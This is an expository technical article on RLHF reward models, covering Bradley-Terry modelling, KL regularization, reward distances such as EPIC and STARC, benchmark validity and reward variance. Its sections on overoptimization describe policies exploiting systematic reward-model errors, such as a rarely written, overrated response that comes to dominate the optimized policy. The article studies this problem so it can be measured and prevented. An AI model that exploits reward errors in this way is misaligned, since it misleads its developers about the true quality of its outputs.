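# Regularized reward models: ease of optimization and faithfulness to human judgement

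## From human comparisons to an optimized policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it for tasks such as summarizing, advising and conversation, where no program can check a response but a reader can usually tell which of two is better. They collect many such comparisons and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score well.

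*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the method to train models that summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general requests with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers software can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the two kinds of training as complementary, since automatic checkers measure a narrow kind of quality that leaves out helpfulness, safety, tone and style.

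Engineers rarely optimize a reward model's score alone. They add regularizers, which are terms or constraints on the training of the reward model or the language model. Regularizers can make training faster and more stable, but they can also make the score less faithful to the human judgements it is based on.

### Comparisons and the reward model

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Later datasets also use pairwise comparisons. *RRC* (2026), for example, uses one with 40,500 labeled preferences, each with written feedback.

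Because people disagree, a reward model has to predict how often they will choose one response over another. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. It turns the gap between two rewards into a choice probability:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, so each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

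The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer, the one that predicts the next word, replaced by a layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes the logistic loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. When 73% of labelers choose B over A, the average loss is lowest when B scores about 1 point higher than A. Widening the gap further would add more loss on the 27% of choices that favored A than it would remove on the rest, while narrowing it would add more loss on the 73% that favored B than it would remove on the others. The size of the gap therefore depends on how often people choose each response.

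The loss depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, so comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scale. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no predicted choice, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and a score of 3 for tax advice therefore aren't comparable. Developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Comparisons do constrain the size of the units, because doubling every reward can raise the predicted probability that people prefer one response over another from 73% to 88%.

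Some recent reward models write a verdict instead of outputting a number. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that compares each new response with a fixed "anchor" response. Its verdict is the main training reward.

### The objective and its solution

The language model in training is called the policy, written π, because what matters about it here is the probability it assigns to each response. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model from which training starts. Developers usually seek the policy that maximizes

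average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that the policy produces, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by a coefficient β, and it is subtracted from the reward. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty because it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

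This problem has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it by moving the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term. For a single prompt the objective then becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), with π* = π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z.

Z is the sum of π_ref · exp(r/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Adding a constant to every reward for the prompt multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor, which cancels, so π* is the same wherever the reward's zero point is set.

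For example, a prompt might have only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their human rewards are 0, 1 and 2. People therefore choose B over A 73% of the time, C over B 73% of the time, and C over A 88% of the time. At β = 1, the unnormalized weights are 0.6, 0.3 · e = 0.82 and 0.1 · e² = 0.74. Dividing them by their sum, Z = 2.15, gives the optimum in the table below. The last column shows the results for best-of-3, a simpler procedure explained in the next part.

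| | Human reward | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 1 | Best-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Mean human reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The optimum more than doubles the mean reward while diverging from the reference policy by 0.30 nats. B is still the most likely response, although people like it less than C, because the reference policy gave it three times C's probability. A policy that always answered C would get the full reward of 2 but would diverge by 2.30 nats, so its penalized value would be −0.30, which is worse than the reference policy's. Without the penalty, that policy would be optimal, because pure reward maximization puts all probability on the top-scored response, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*.

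### Two ways to optimize

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, since it runs over every possible text. Practitioners approach the optimum by sampling instead.

In policy-gradient training, the policy writes several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then raises the probability of responses that scored above a baseline, such as the average for that prompt, and lowers the probability of the others, in proportion to the difference. The KL penalty subtracts β · log(π/π_ref) from each response's score. At the start of training in the three-response example, the deduction is zero and the average is 0.5, so C is 1.5 above the baseline, B is 0.5 above it and A is 0.5 below. As C becomes more common, its deduction grows, while A becomes rarer than at the start, so its deduction turns negative and raises its score. At the optimum, all three penalized scores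 equal 0.77, so none differs from the baseline and the probabilities stop changing.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues used, also limits how much any single update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Beam's developers used, takes its baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt. Such training needs many scored responses. One run in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used about 307,000, with 600 steps, 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt.

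Best-of-n requires no training of the policy, but the model must write n responses every time it is used. The reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound grows slowly, from about 4.5 nats for n = 256 to about 10 nats for n = 60,000, the number of samples in the largest test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). In the three-response example, best-of-3 reaches nearly the same mean reward as the optimum but moves slightly further from the reference policy.

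Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which avoids both procedures. DPO rearranges the formula for π* so that the policy's own probabilities define the reward, then trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The reward model is implicit in the policy.

### Faithfulness and optimizability

A reward is faithful to the extent that it preserves how people rank responses, how strongly they hold each preference, and how their views vary from person to person.

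Order is the least demanding requirement. In the example, any reward that ranks C above B and B above A preserves it. Suppose a reward model gives C a reward of 4 instead of 2. Best-of-n depends only on order, so it returns the same responses as before, but C's probability under the KL-regularized optimum rises from 0.34 to 0.79. The altered reward also implies that people choose C over B 95% of the time, when they do so 73% of the time. An accuracy score that counts correctly ordered pairs would miss this error in preference strength.

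The spread of people's preferences is harder to keep, because a reward model gives each response a single number. A 73% preference for B over A can arise when everyone mildly prefers B, or when 73% of people firmly prefer B and 27% firmly prefer A. Both cases produce the same pooled comparisons and the same fitted reward gap of 1.

Optimizability is how quickly and stably an optimizer can raise a given reward from a given starting policy. The formula for the optimum doesn't show how quickly or stably an optimizer will reach it. When the reference policy produces C with probability 0.1, a batch of eight responses contains no C 43% of the time. If that probability were 0.001, 99% of batches would contain no C, and the optimizer would almost never receive the high reward for C, even though people's judgements would be the same in both cases.

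A regularizer can act at several points between the comparisons and the finished policy:

- During the training of the reward model, engineers can add a term to its loss, for instance one that discourages very large scores.
- They can combine several reward models, by averaging their scores or, more cautiously, by subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from the score.
- They can transform the finished score. Beam's developers subtracted a penalty proportional to the length of the answer, because their reward model favored long ones.
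- They can restrain the policy, as the KL penalty does.

Changes to the reward model or its score alter r in the expression π_ref · exp(r/β). Restraints on the policy alter β, the reference policy or the measure of distance. Either kind can change the final policy without new human judgements.

### Gold rewards in place of people

To find out whether a change has harmed true quality, researchers need a score independent of the one that training optimizes. The optimized score is the proxy reward, and the independent score is the gold reward. Ideally the gold reward would come from people, but their time is expensive. Estimating one win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 judgements, and a study of training needs such estimates at many stages of many runs. Wang and colleagues scored 500 responses after every ten steps in each of twelve main runs, for a total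 of 360,000 responses.

Gao and colleagues introduced the substitute for human judgement that most later experiments adopt. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model of Ouyang and colleagues as the gold reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxies on those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. This setup lets researchers detect overoptimization, the stage at which further gains in proxy reward lower gold reward. The gold model has to be more capable than the proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaced an 8-billion-parameter gold model with GPT-4.1 Nano when it moved to larger policies and proxies.

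How the gold model labels pairs also matters. Gao and colleagues always marked the higher-scored response as preferred. In the three-response example, B and C would each beat A in 100% of comparisons, so the labels would show the order of preference but not its strength. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested both this kind of label and labels drawn at random according to Bradley-Terry probabilities, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 pairs.

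A gold model is itself a reward model, and these experiments cannot detect its errors. Gao and colleagues identified the main gap, which is that a synthetic setup leaves out differences between labels and what people actually want, as when labelers choose an answer that only appears good. They also warned that reward models tend to resemble one another, so a proxy and its gold model may share mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) similarly treats its gold model, which was trained on Reddit votes on stories, as a learned reference point and not an independent measure of writing quality. A gold model that gives one score per response also cannot show whose preferences a policy no longer reflects.

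Researchers have partial remedies. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models from different families and checked the result against separate judge models, which agreed with the gold reward on 85% to 87% of pairs, but the judges are models too. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) keeps human ratings as the target, which limits it to 1,600 summaries that people had already rated. Beam's developers used human raters as a final check. Their in-house tournament predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with a rival model, GLM 5.2, and it won 56.3% when people judged. The two figures are close, but an average over many prompts can hide errors that cancel out.

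People add regularizers because an unmodified reward is often slow to optimize, or leads to bad results when a policy optimizes it too far. When does making optimization easier sacrifice true quality or some people's preferences, and when does it sacrifice neither?

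## Measuring how far a reward is from what people judged

Researchers need to measure the gap between a reward and people's judgements to tell whether a regularizer has made the reward less faithful. Pairwise accuracy measures only whether the reward puts responses in the same order as people do. Calibration measures whether it also matches the strength of their preferences. Distances between reward functions compare whole sets of scores. Worst-case regret is the most a policy could lose, as judged by people, by following the wrong scores.

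### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks the same way people do. *RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used benchmark, measures accuracy on prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected response. The prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety.

When people disagree, even a perfectly faithful reward model cannot match every vote. In the three-response example, people are split on every pair, so a model that scores the responses exactly as they do agrees with only about 78% of votes. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) gathered 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two unnamed models. The best dedicated reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6% of the votes that weren't ties. Accuracy doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from the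 model's errors and how much from disagreement among voters. It also doesn't show whose votes the model gets wrong, which personalized benchmarks try to measure.

Other benchmarks use pairs in which one response is plainly worse. Their builders often take the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can do well by recognizing the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used the same model to write both responses in most pairs and introduced small errors into one. Two of its answers about Schrödinger's cat differ by one word, "superposition" in the correct answer and "entanglement" in the wrong one. One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer wrong answer 4.66.

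Liu and colleagues also produced each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. When the wrong response had the more elaborate style, Skywork-Reward, then a leading reward model, scored the correct response higher only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Calibration is how closely a model's predicted choice probabilities match how often people make each choice. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers group comparisons by predicted probability, measure the gap between the predicted and observed rates in each group, and average the gaps. If a model predicts 90% for a group of comparisons and people make the predicted choice in 73% of them, the gap is 17 percentage points.

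A reward model can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell a good response from a bad one. This is true of a model that always predicts 50% when the two responses in each pair appear in random order. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that calibration error had a rank correlation of 0.17 with the quality of the resulting policy under best-of-n, and 0.06 under PPO. For pairwise accuracy, both correlations were about 0.64.

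*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of preference strength that doesn't need choice frequencies. Some of its prompts have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than any gap among the correct ones.

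### Distances between reward functions

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons not to evaluate a reward simply by training a policy on it and seeing how well the policy does. The policy can do badly because the optimizer failed, even if the reward was right. It can also do well even though the reward was wrong. For example, a reward model that correctly ranks answer C first but wrongly ranks A above B leads to a policy that always answers C, so the error stays hidden until something, such as a safety filter, rules C out.

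One proposal is to compare the reward functions directly. A useful distance standardizes both rewards first, because subtracting one from the other doesn't show whether they favor the same policies. The rewards (0, 1, 2) and (100, 101, 102) differ greatly as numbers but favor the same policies, while (0, 0.01, 0.02) and (0, −0.01, −0.02) are almost equal as numbers but favor opposite policies.

The first step in standardizing a reward is canonicalization, which removes differences that cannot change behavior. When the policy writes one response and receives one score, canonicalization subtracts the average score for the prompt to remove the arbitrary zero point.

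Tasks with several steps allow another harmless change, called potential shaping. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Whatever the policy gains on entering a state, it gives back on leaving, so the total added depends only on where it started. Gleave and colleagues' distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes shaping by replacing each reward with

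C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where a is the action taken, and the average E runs over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. The first two terms in the average cancel any potential added at s′ and s, and the last removes a constant shift.

Normalization then removes the scale, so that doubling every score makes no difference. EPIC does this by taking the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonicalized rewards and setting

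distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The result is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

In the three-response example, with equal weight on each response, subtracting the average turns the human rewards into (−1, 0, 1). A reward model that does not distinguish A from B might give the scores (0, 0, 2), which become (−0.67, −0.67, 1.33). Their correlation with the human rewards is 0.866, so the distance is 0.26. Suppose an engineer instead passes the human rewards through the sigmoid function σ(r − 0.5), where 0.5 is the reference policy's mean reward. The scores become (0.38, 0.62, 0.82). Their correlation with the human rewards is 0.998, so the distance is 0.03.

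### Bounding regret from above and below

A distance between a proxy reward and human judgement is useful if it shows how much human reward a policy might lose. Suppose the proxy scores policy A at least as high as policy B, but people would give A a lower reward. Switching from B to A then loses human reward. Worst-case regret is the largest such loss over all pairs of policies, divided by the difference in human reward between the best and worst policies.

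For the scores (0, 0, 2), the worst switch is from always answering B to always answering A. Both policies score 0 under the proxy, but the switch loses 1 of the 2 available points of human reward, a regret of 50%. For (0, 1, 4), the worst switch is from always answering B to answering A 75% of the time and C 25% of the time. Both policies score 1 under the proxy, but the human reward falls from 1 to 0.5, a regret of 25%.

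The table compares the measures for five sets of scores. The calibration column gives the average error, in percentage points, in the three predicted choice probabilities.

| Scores for A, B, C | Pairs in the right order | Calibration error | Distance | Worst-case regret | Probability of C at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (human) | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.34 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 3 of 3 | 13 | 0 | 0% | 0.66 |
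| 0, 1, 4 | 3 of 3 | 11 | 0.14 | 25% | 0.79 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 2 of 3 | 13 | 0.26 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 0.38, 0.62, 0.82 | 3 of 3 | 21 | 0.03 | 6% | 0.14 |

Accuracy does not detect three of the four alterations. Distance follows regret closely. In the three cases where both are above zero, regret, expressed as a fraction, is between 1.7 and 2 times the distance.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, call a distance sound if it bounds regret from above, meaning that regret never exceeds some fixed multiple of the distance. A small distance then guarantees low regret. They call a distance complete if it bounds worst-case regret from below, meaning that worst-case regret is always at least some fixed multiple of the distance. A large distance then means that some choice of policies would lead to high regret.

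Their own distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics, form a family with the same general recipe:

d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)), with s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R)).

Here c canonicalizes the reward, n measures its size, and m measures the distance between the standardized results. Different choices of c, n and m give different members of the family. One choice of c is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

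where V(s) is the average total reward that some fixed policy earns from state s onwards, and E averages over what can actually happen after the action. For a single response, this is the score minus the policy's average score, much like the baseline in policy-gradient training.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound and complete, and that any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. They also prove that EPIC has neither property, because it compares rewards for individual outcomes, including outcomes that a policy cannot control.

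Suppose a model answers yes or no, and a coin toss then decides a bonus. Heads gives 100 points to yes and −100 to no, and tails does the reverse. The bonus averages zero for either answer, so no policy can gain from it. Two rewards share this bonus, but one adds a point for yes and subtracts a point for no, while the other does the opposite. They favor opposite answers, so optimizing the wrong one causes the largest possible regret, or loss in expected reward. The shared bonus dominates the correlation, however, so the EPIC distance is only about 0.01. A larger bonus would shrink the distance further without reducing the regret, so no fixed multiple of the distance can bound the regret. STARC averages over the coin toss first, which removes the bonus and leaves two opposite rewards.

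Gleave and colleagues proved an upper bound for EPIC that still holds here. Their bound multiplies the distance by the size of the reward, including the bonus, whereas Skalse and colleagues compare the loss with what a policy could have gained. This comparison is more informative because losing 2 points means losing everything if a policy could have gained only 2.

The lower bound on regret fails for EPIC because two rewards can rank all policies identically in every environment and still be a positive distance apart. Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no distance can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments, because every policy has zero regret if actions have no effect. STARC avoids this problem by using the transition probabilities of a particular environment, which researchers must know or be able to sample.

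In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC metric had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates in larger environments are rougher. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is zero. The estimates still put five rewards in the expected order.

For a single prompt and a single response, with nothing random afterwards, EPIC equals half the STARC distance that uses the Euclidean norm. EPIC's flaws matter more when a policy takes many steps and chance affects the results.

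Both distances ignore the scale of the rewards, but scale changes the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Doubling the human rewards leaves the distance at zero but raises the probability of C at the optimum from 0.34 to 0.66, because it has the same effect as halving β. The sigmoid scores are so compressed that C's probability is only 0.14, and the policy's mean human reward is 0.61 instead of 1.06. Lowering β to 0.22 recovers nearly all of the lost reward. A small distance therefore means that a reward can lead to a good policy once β is tuned, but it doesn't show whether the current β is right or whether the scores still reflect the strength of people's preferences.

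Computing any of these distances requires the true reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers usually train a reward model because they don't have the true reward. In practice, researchers measure the distance to a gold model instead, so the gold model's errors affect the result.

### Responses that the data rarely contain

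The distance between a reward and human judgements is an average over responses, so it depends on how much weight each response gets. If the weights come from the reference policy, a large error on a rare response barely affects the distance. But optimizing against the reward may make that response more likely.

Suppose the prompt in the example has a fourth response, D, which the reference policy produces once in 10,000 times. People give D a reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 10 and is otherwise perfect. Weighted by the reference policy, the reward model's average error is 0.001 points and its distance from the human rewards is 0.07. A random sample of pairs would almost never include D, so accuracy would look nearly perfect too.

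But at β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies D's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and produces D 51% of the time. Its mean human reward is 0.53, half what it would earn with a correct reward model and barely above the reference policy's 0.50.

Gleave and colleagues' upper bound includes a factor K that reflects this problem. K is the largest ratio of how often an optimized policy visits an outcome to the weight the distance gives that outcome. For a policy that always answers D, K is 10,000, so the bound is far larger than any possible loss.

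Equal weights would expose the error, since the distance would then be 0.83. But almost all possible texts are gibberish, and nobody has trained the reward model to score them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) similarly objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the data give every possible outcome a nonzero probability, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But the error has to be small relative to the probability of the rarest outcome. A response of 200 words, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so no realistic test could establish that the error is low enough.

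They also prove that for any fixed limit on average error, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model to stay within the limit and still lead to a policy with high regret. A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem if the reference policy gives some bad responses a low enough probability, as it does with D. These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model can stay within the limit, but how often ordinary training produces one is an empirical question.

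### From benchmark scores to trained policies

If a reward model's errors were independent random noise, accuracy would be enough to predict how a policy turns out. Wen and colleagues work out the case where the proxy reward is the gold reward plus noise and both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations σ_r and σ. Selecting responses for high proxy reward then yields

σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

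units of gold reward for each unit of proxy reward. When the noise varies as much as the gold reward, accuracy is 75% and half of the gain in proxy reward is real. At 90% accuracy, about nine-tenths of it is real.

Their experiments only partly fit this. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold reward for the other nine. Across the 90 pairs, the rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench data and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different policies. With one gold model, gold reward hardly fell during optimization, while with another it fell for nearly all the proxies. Independent noise cannot explain such a fall, which points to systematic errors that the optimizer exploited.

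Frick and colleagues tested the link using human votes. They used nine reward models to pick preferred and rejected responses to 8,000 prompts, then trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the results with DPO. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the trained models and three unmodified ones. The best trained model scored 1216 and the original scored 1178, a gap that on the Arena's usual scale means the trained model would win about 55% of comparisons between them. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, though by less than the margin of error.

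Accuracy on individual human votes predicted these results best. Measures of whether a reward model ranked 20 language models in the right overall order had almost no correlation with the results. A reward model can get this ranking right while making many errors on individual responses, and training uses the individual scores.

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest category predicted the results better than its average accuracy did. The correlation reached 0.80 when they used accuracy near the bottom of each model's range across categories such as math, coding and instruction following. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Among the top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

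These figures are imprecise. With nine models, even Frick and colleagues' overall correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and they compared many measures before finding the best. They also trained the policy with DPO on responses from the original model, so it could not search for new responses that the reward model overrated.

Malik and colleagues tested more reward models and used PPO. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, most of them from real conversations that earlier benchmarks had not used. In five of the domains, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth domain has prompts with several correct answers. Models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench.

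The benchmark predicts best-of-n performance well. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests, then used each of 113 reward models to choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it chose was 0.87.

Results under PPO were different. The researchers trained the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tests. Before training, the average was 54.1. The table shows five of the runs. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column. "Tulu" and "Skywork" are two collections of preference data, and the prompts for PPO came from the Tulu collection.

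| Starting point of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17 was also the best at choosing among 16 responses, but training on it barely improved the policy. A reward model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark raised the policy's average by 6 points. Nine reward models matched the policy in both origin and training prompts and scored from 50 to 69 on the benchmark. Differences within that range made almost no difference to the trained policies, which all ended between 59.5 and 60.7. The benchmark did identify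 the very bad reward models.

Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to two kinds of mismatch. Three of the lagging reward models started from a different language model than the policy did, and two had trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. These models still lagged when the researchers lowered the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325. Five reward models are too few to show how general the pattern is, but they also scored well on RM-Bench and on Frick and colleagues' benchmark, so the problem isn't limited to RewardBench 2.

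The accuracy that matters in training is on-policy accuracy, meaning accuracy on responses that the current policy writes to the training prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may be misleading when those prompts or responses differ substantially from the benchmark's. Benchmark and on-policy accuracy can also diverge during training, as the policy moves towards responses that were rare at the start. The Llama-based reward model chose well among the starting policy's responses, so a test of on-policy accuracy before training might not have revealed the problem.

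Wen and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, probably because their reward models differed from one another in fewer ways. When they replaced the benchmark's responses with ones written by the model they were about to optimize, the correlation between accuracy and policy quality fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. Malik and colleagues compared reward models with different origins and training prompts, but Wen and colleagues' all started from the same language model as the policy and differed only in how many training labels were wrong. Errors of that kind probably affect all responses to a similar degree.

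Choosing test pairs well can narrow the gap between benchmark and on-policy accuracy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025) recommends pairs that differ in little besides correctness, many comparisons per prompt, and responses from a variety of models. It also found that tuning a benchmark to track overoptimization extremely closely made it worse at predicting some other results. Even perfect on-policy accuracy would not capture reward variance, which is how much scores vary across the policy's likely responses. This variance affects how quickly training can improve the policy.

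## What makes a reward easy to optimize

A policy-gradient optimizer learns by comparing the scores of responses that the policy writes to the same prompt. When those scores are nearly equal, it has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by Noam Razin and colleagues at Princeton University, shows that the spread of these scores limits how fast training can go. The researchers measure it by reward variance, which for one prompt is

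Var(r) = E[(r(y) − m)²],

where y is a response drawn from the current policy, m is the policy's mean reward, and E averages over such responses.

Reward variance also equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently drawn responses. It therefore depends on the size of the gap, while accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Reward variance differs from disagreement among people, which *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models with a separate variance.

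### Why low variance slows training

In the three-response example, the human rewards of 0, 1 and 2 have a variance of 0.45 under the reference policy. Suppose we replace the bad response D from the previous section with one that people like best, but that the reference policy writes only once in a million times. A reward model that gives A, B, C and D scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 3 ranks them perfectly, but the variance of its scores is only about 0.00005. D is so rare that its high score adds almost nothing to the variance.

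Language models compute a number called a logit for each option and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. In the simplest case, a "tabular" policy with one adjustable logit per response, the gradient of the average reward for response y is

π(y) · (r(y) − m).

This is the direction and strength with which training pushes each logit. Under the human rewards, the push is −0.30 for A and +0.15 each for B and C. Under the compressed scores, all three pushes are 100 times weaker. The push for D is 0.000003, because the formula multiplies its large advantage by its tiny probability. Researchers call such an objective flat. Small changes to the policy in any direction barely alter the average reward, so the optimizer has almost no gradient to follow.

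Razin and colleagues prove a bound for policies that write one token at a time, as real language models do. Let t be the training time needed to raise the average reward for some prompt by a fixed amount. Then

t ≥ constant · V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The constant depends on the size of the gain, the KL coefficient, the maximum length of a response, and how strongly the model's parameters affect its logits. Cutting the variance by a factor of eight doubles the minimum time. The bound applies to gains in any reward, including the gold reward. It assumes an idealized form of training with exact gradients and vanishingly small steps.

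The proof first limits the size of the gradient by splitting responses into two groups, using a threshold c. Responses whose scores lie within c of the mean contribute an amount at most proportional to c. Chebyshev's inequality limits the total probability of the remaining responses to V/c², which also limits their contribution. Setting c to V^(1/3) makes both limits proportional to V^(1/3).

A small gradient at the start could still grow quickly, so the proof also limits how fast the variance V can rise. V grows at a rate of at most a constant times V^(4/3), so a low variance stays low for a time proportional to V^(−1/3). During that time the model's parameters hardly move, and no average reward can change much.

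The minimum time is about 20 times longer for the compressed scores than for the human rewards. For tabular policies, Razin and colleagues prove a stronger bound, with an exponent of −1/2, which makes the minimum time about 91 times longer.

This theorem implies that training is slow when reward variance is low, but not that it is fast when variance is high. *MMR1* (2025) proves a partial converse for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. The expected improvement is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance, but this result covers only improvement in the reward being optimized.

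### When a less accurate reward works better

A reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can still make training arbitrarily slow, because its scores can be very close together. Razin and colleagues prove that this can happen with any starting policy. They also construct an almost completely inaccurate reward that allows fast training. It scores one good response far above all the others and ranks the rest in reverse order. With 1,000 possible responses, it orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. If the KL penalty is small enough, training time is at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the good response's starting probability.

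These are extreme cases, and they don't imply that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues show that both fast and slow rewards exist at almost any level of accuracy.

Some errors in a proxy can speed up training at first. Suppose a proxy swaps the scores of B and C in the original example, giving B a score of 2 and C a score of 1. For a tabular policy, human reward initially rises 40% faster than if training used the human rewards. This is because B is three times as common as C, so overrating it shifts probability away from A faster. But the proxy's optimum is worse, with a mean human reward of 0.89 at β = 1, compared with 1.06 for the correct scores.

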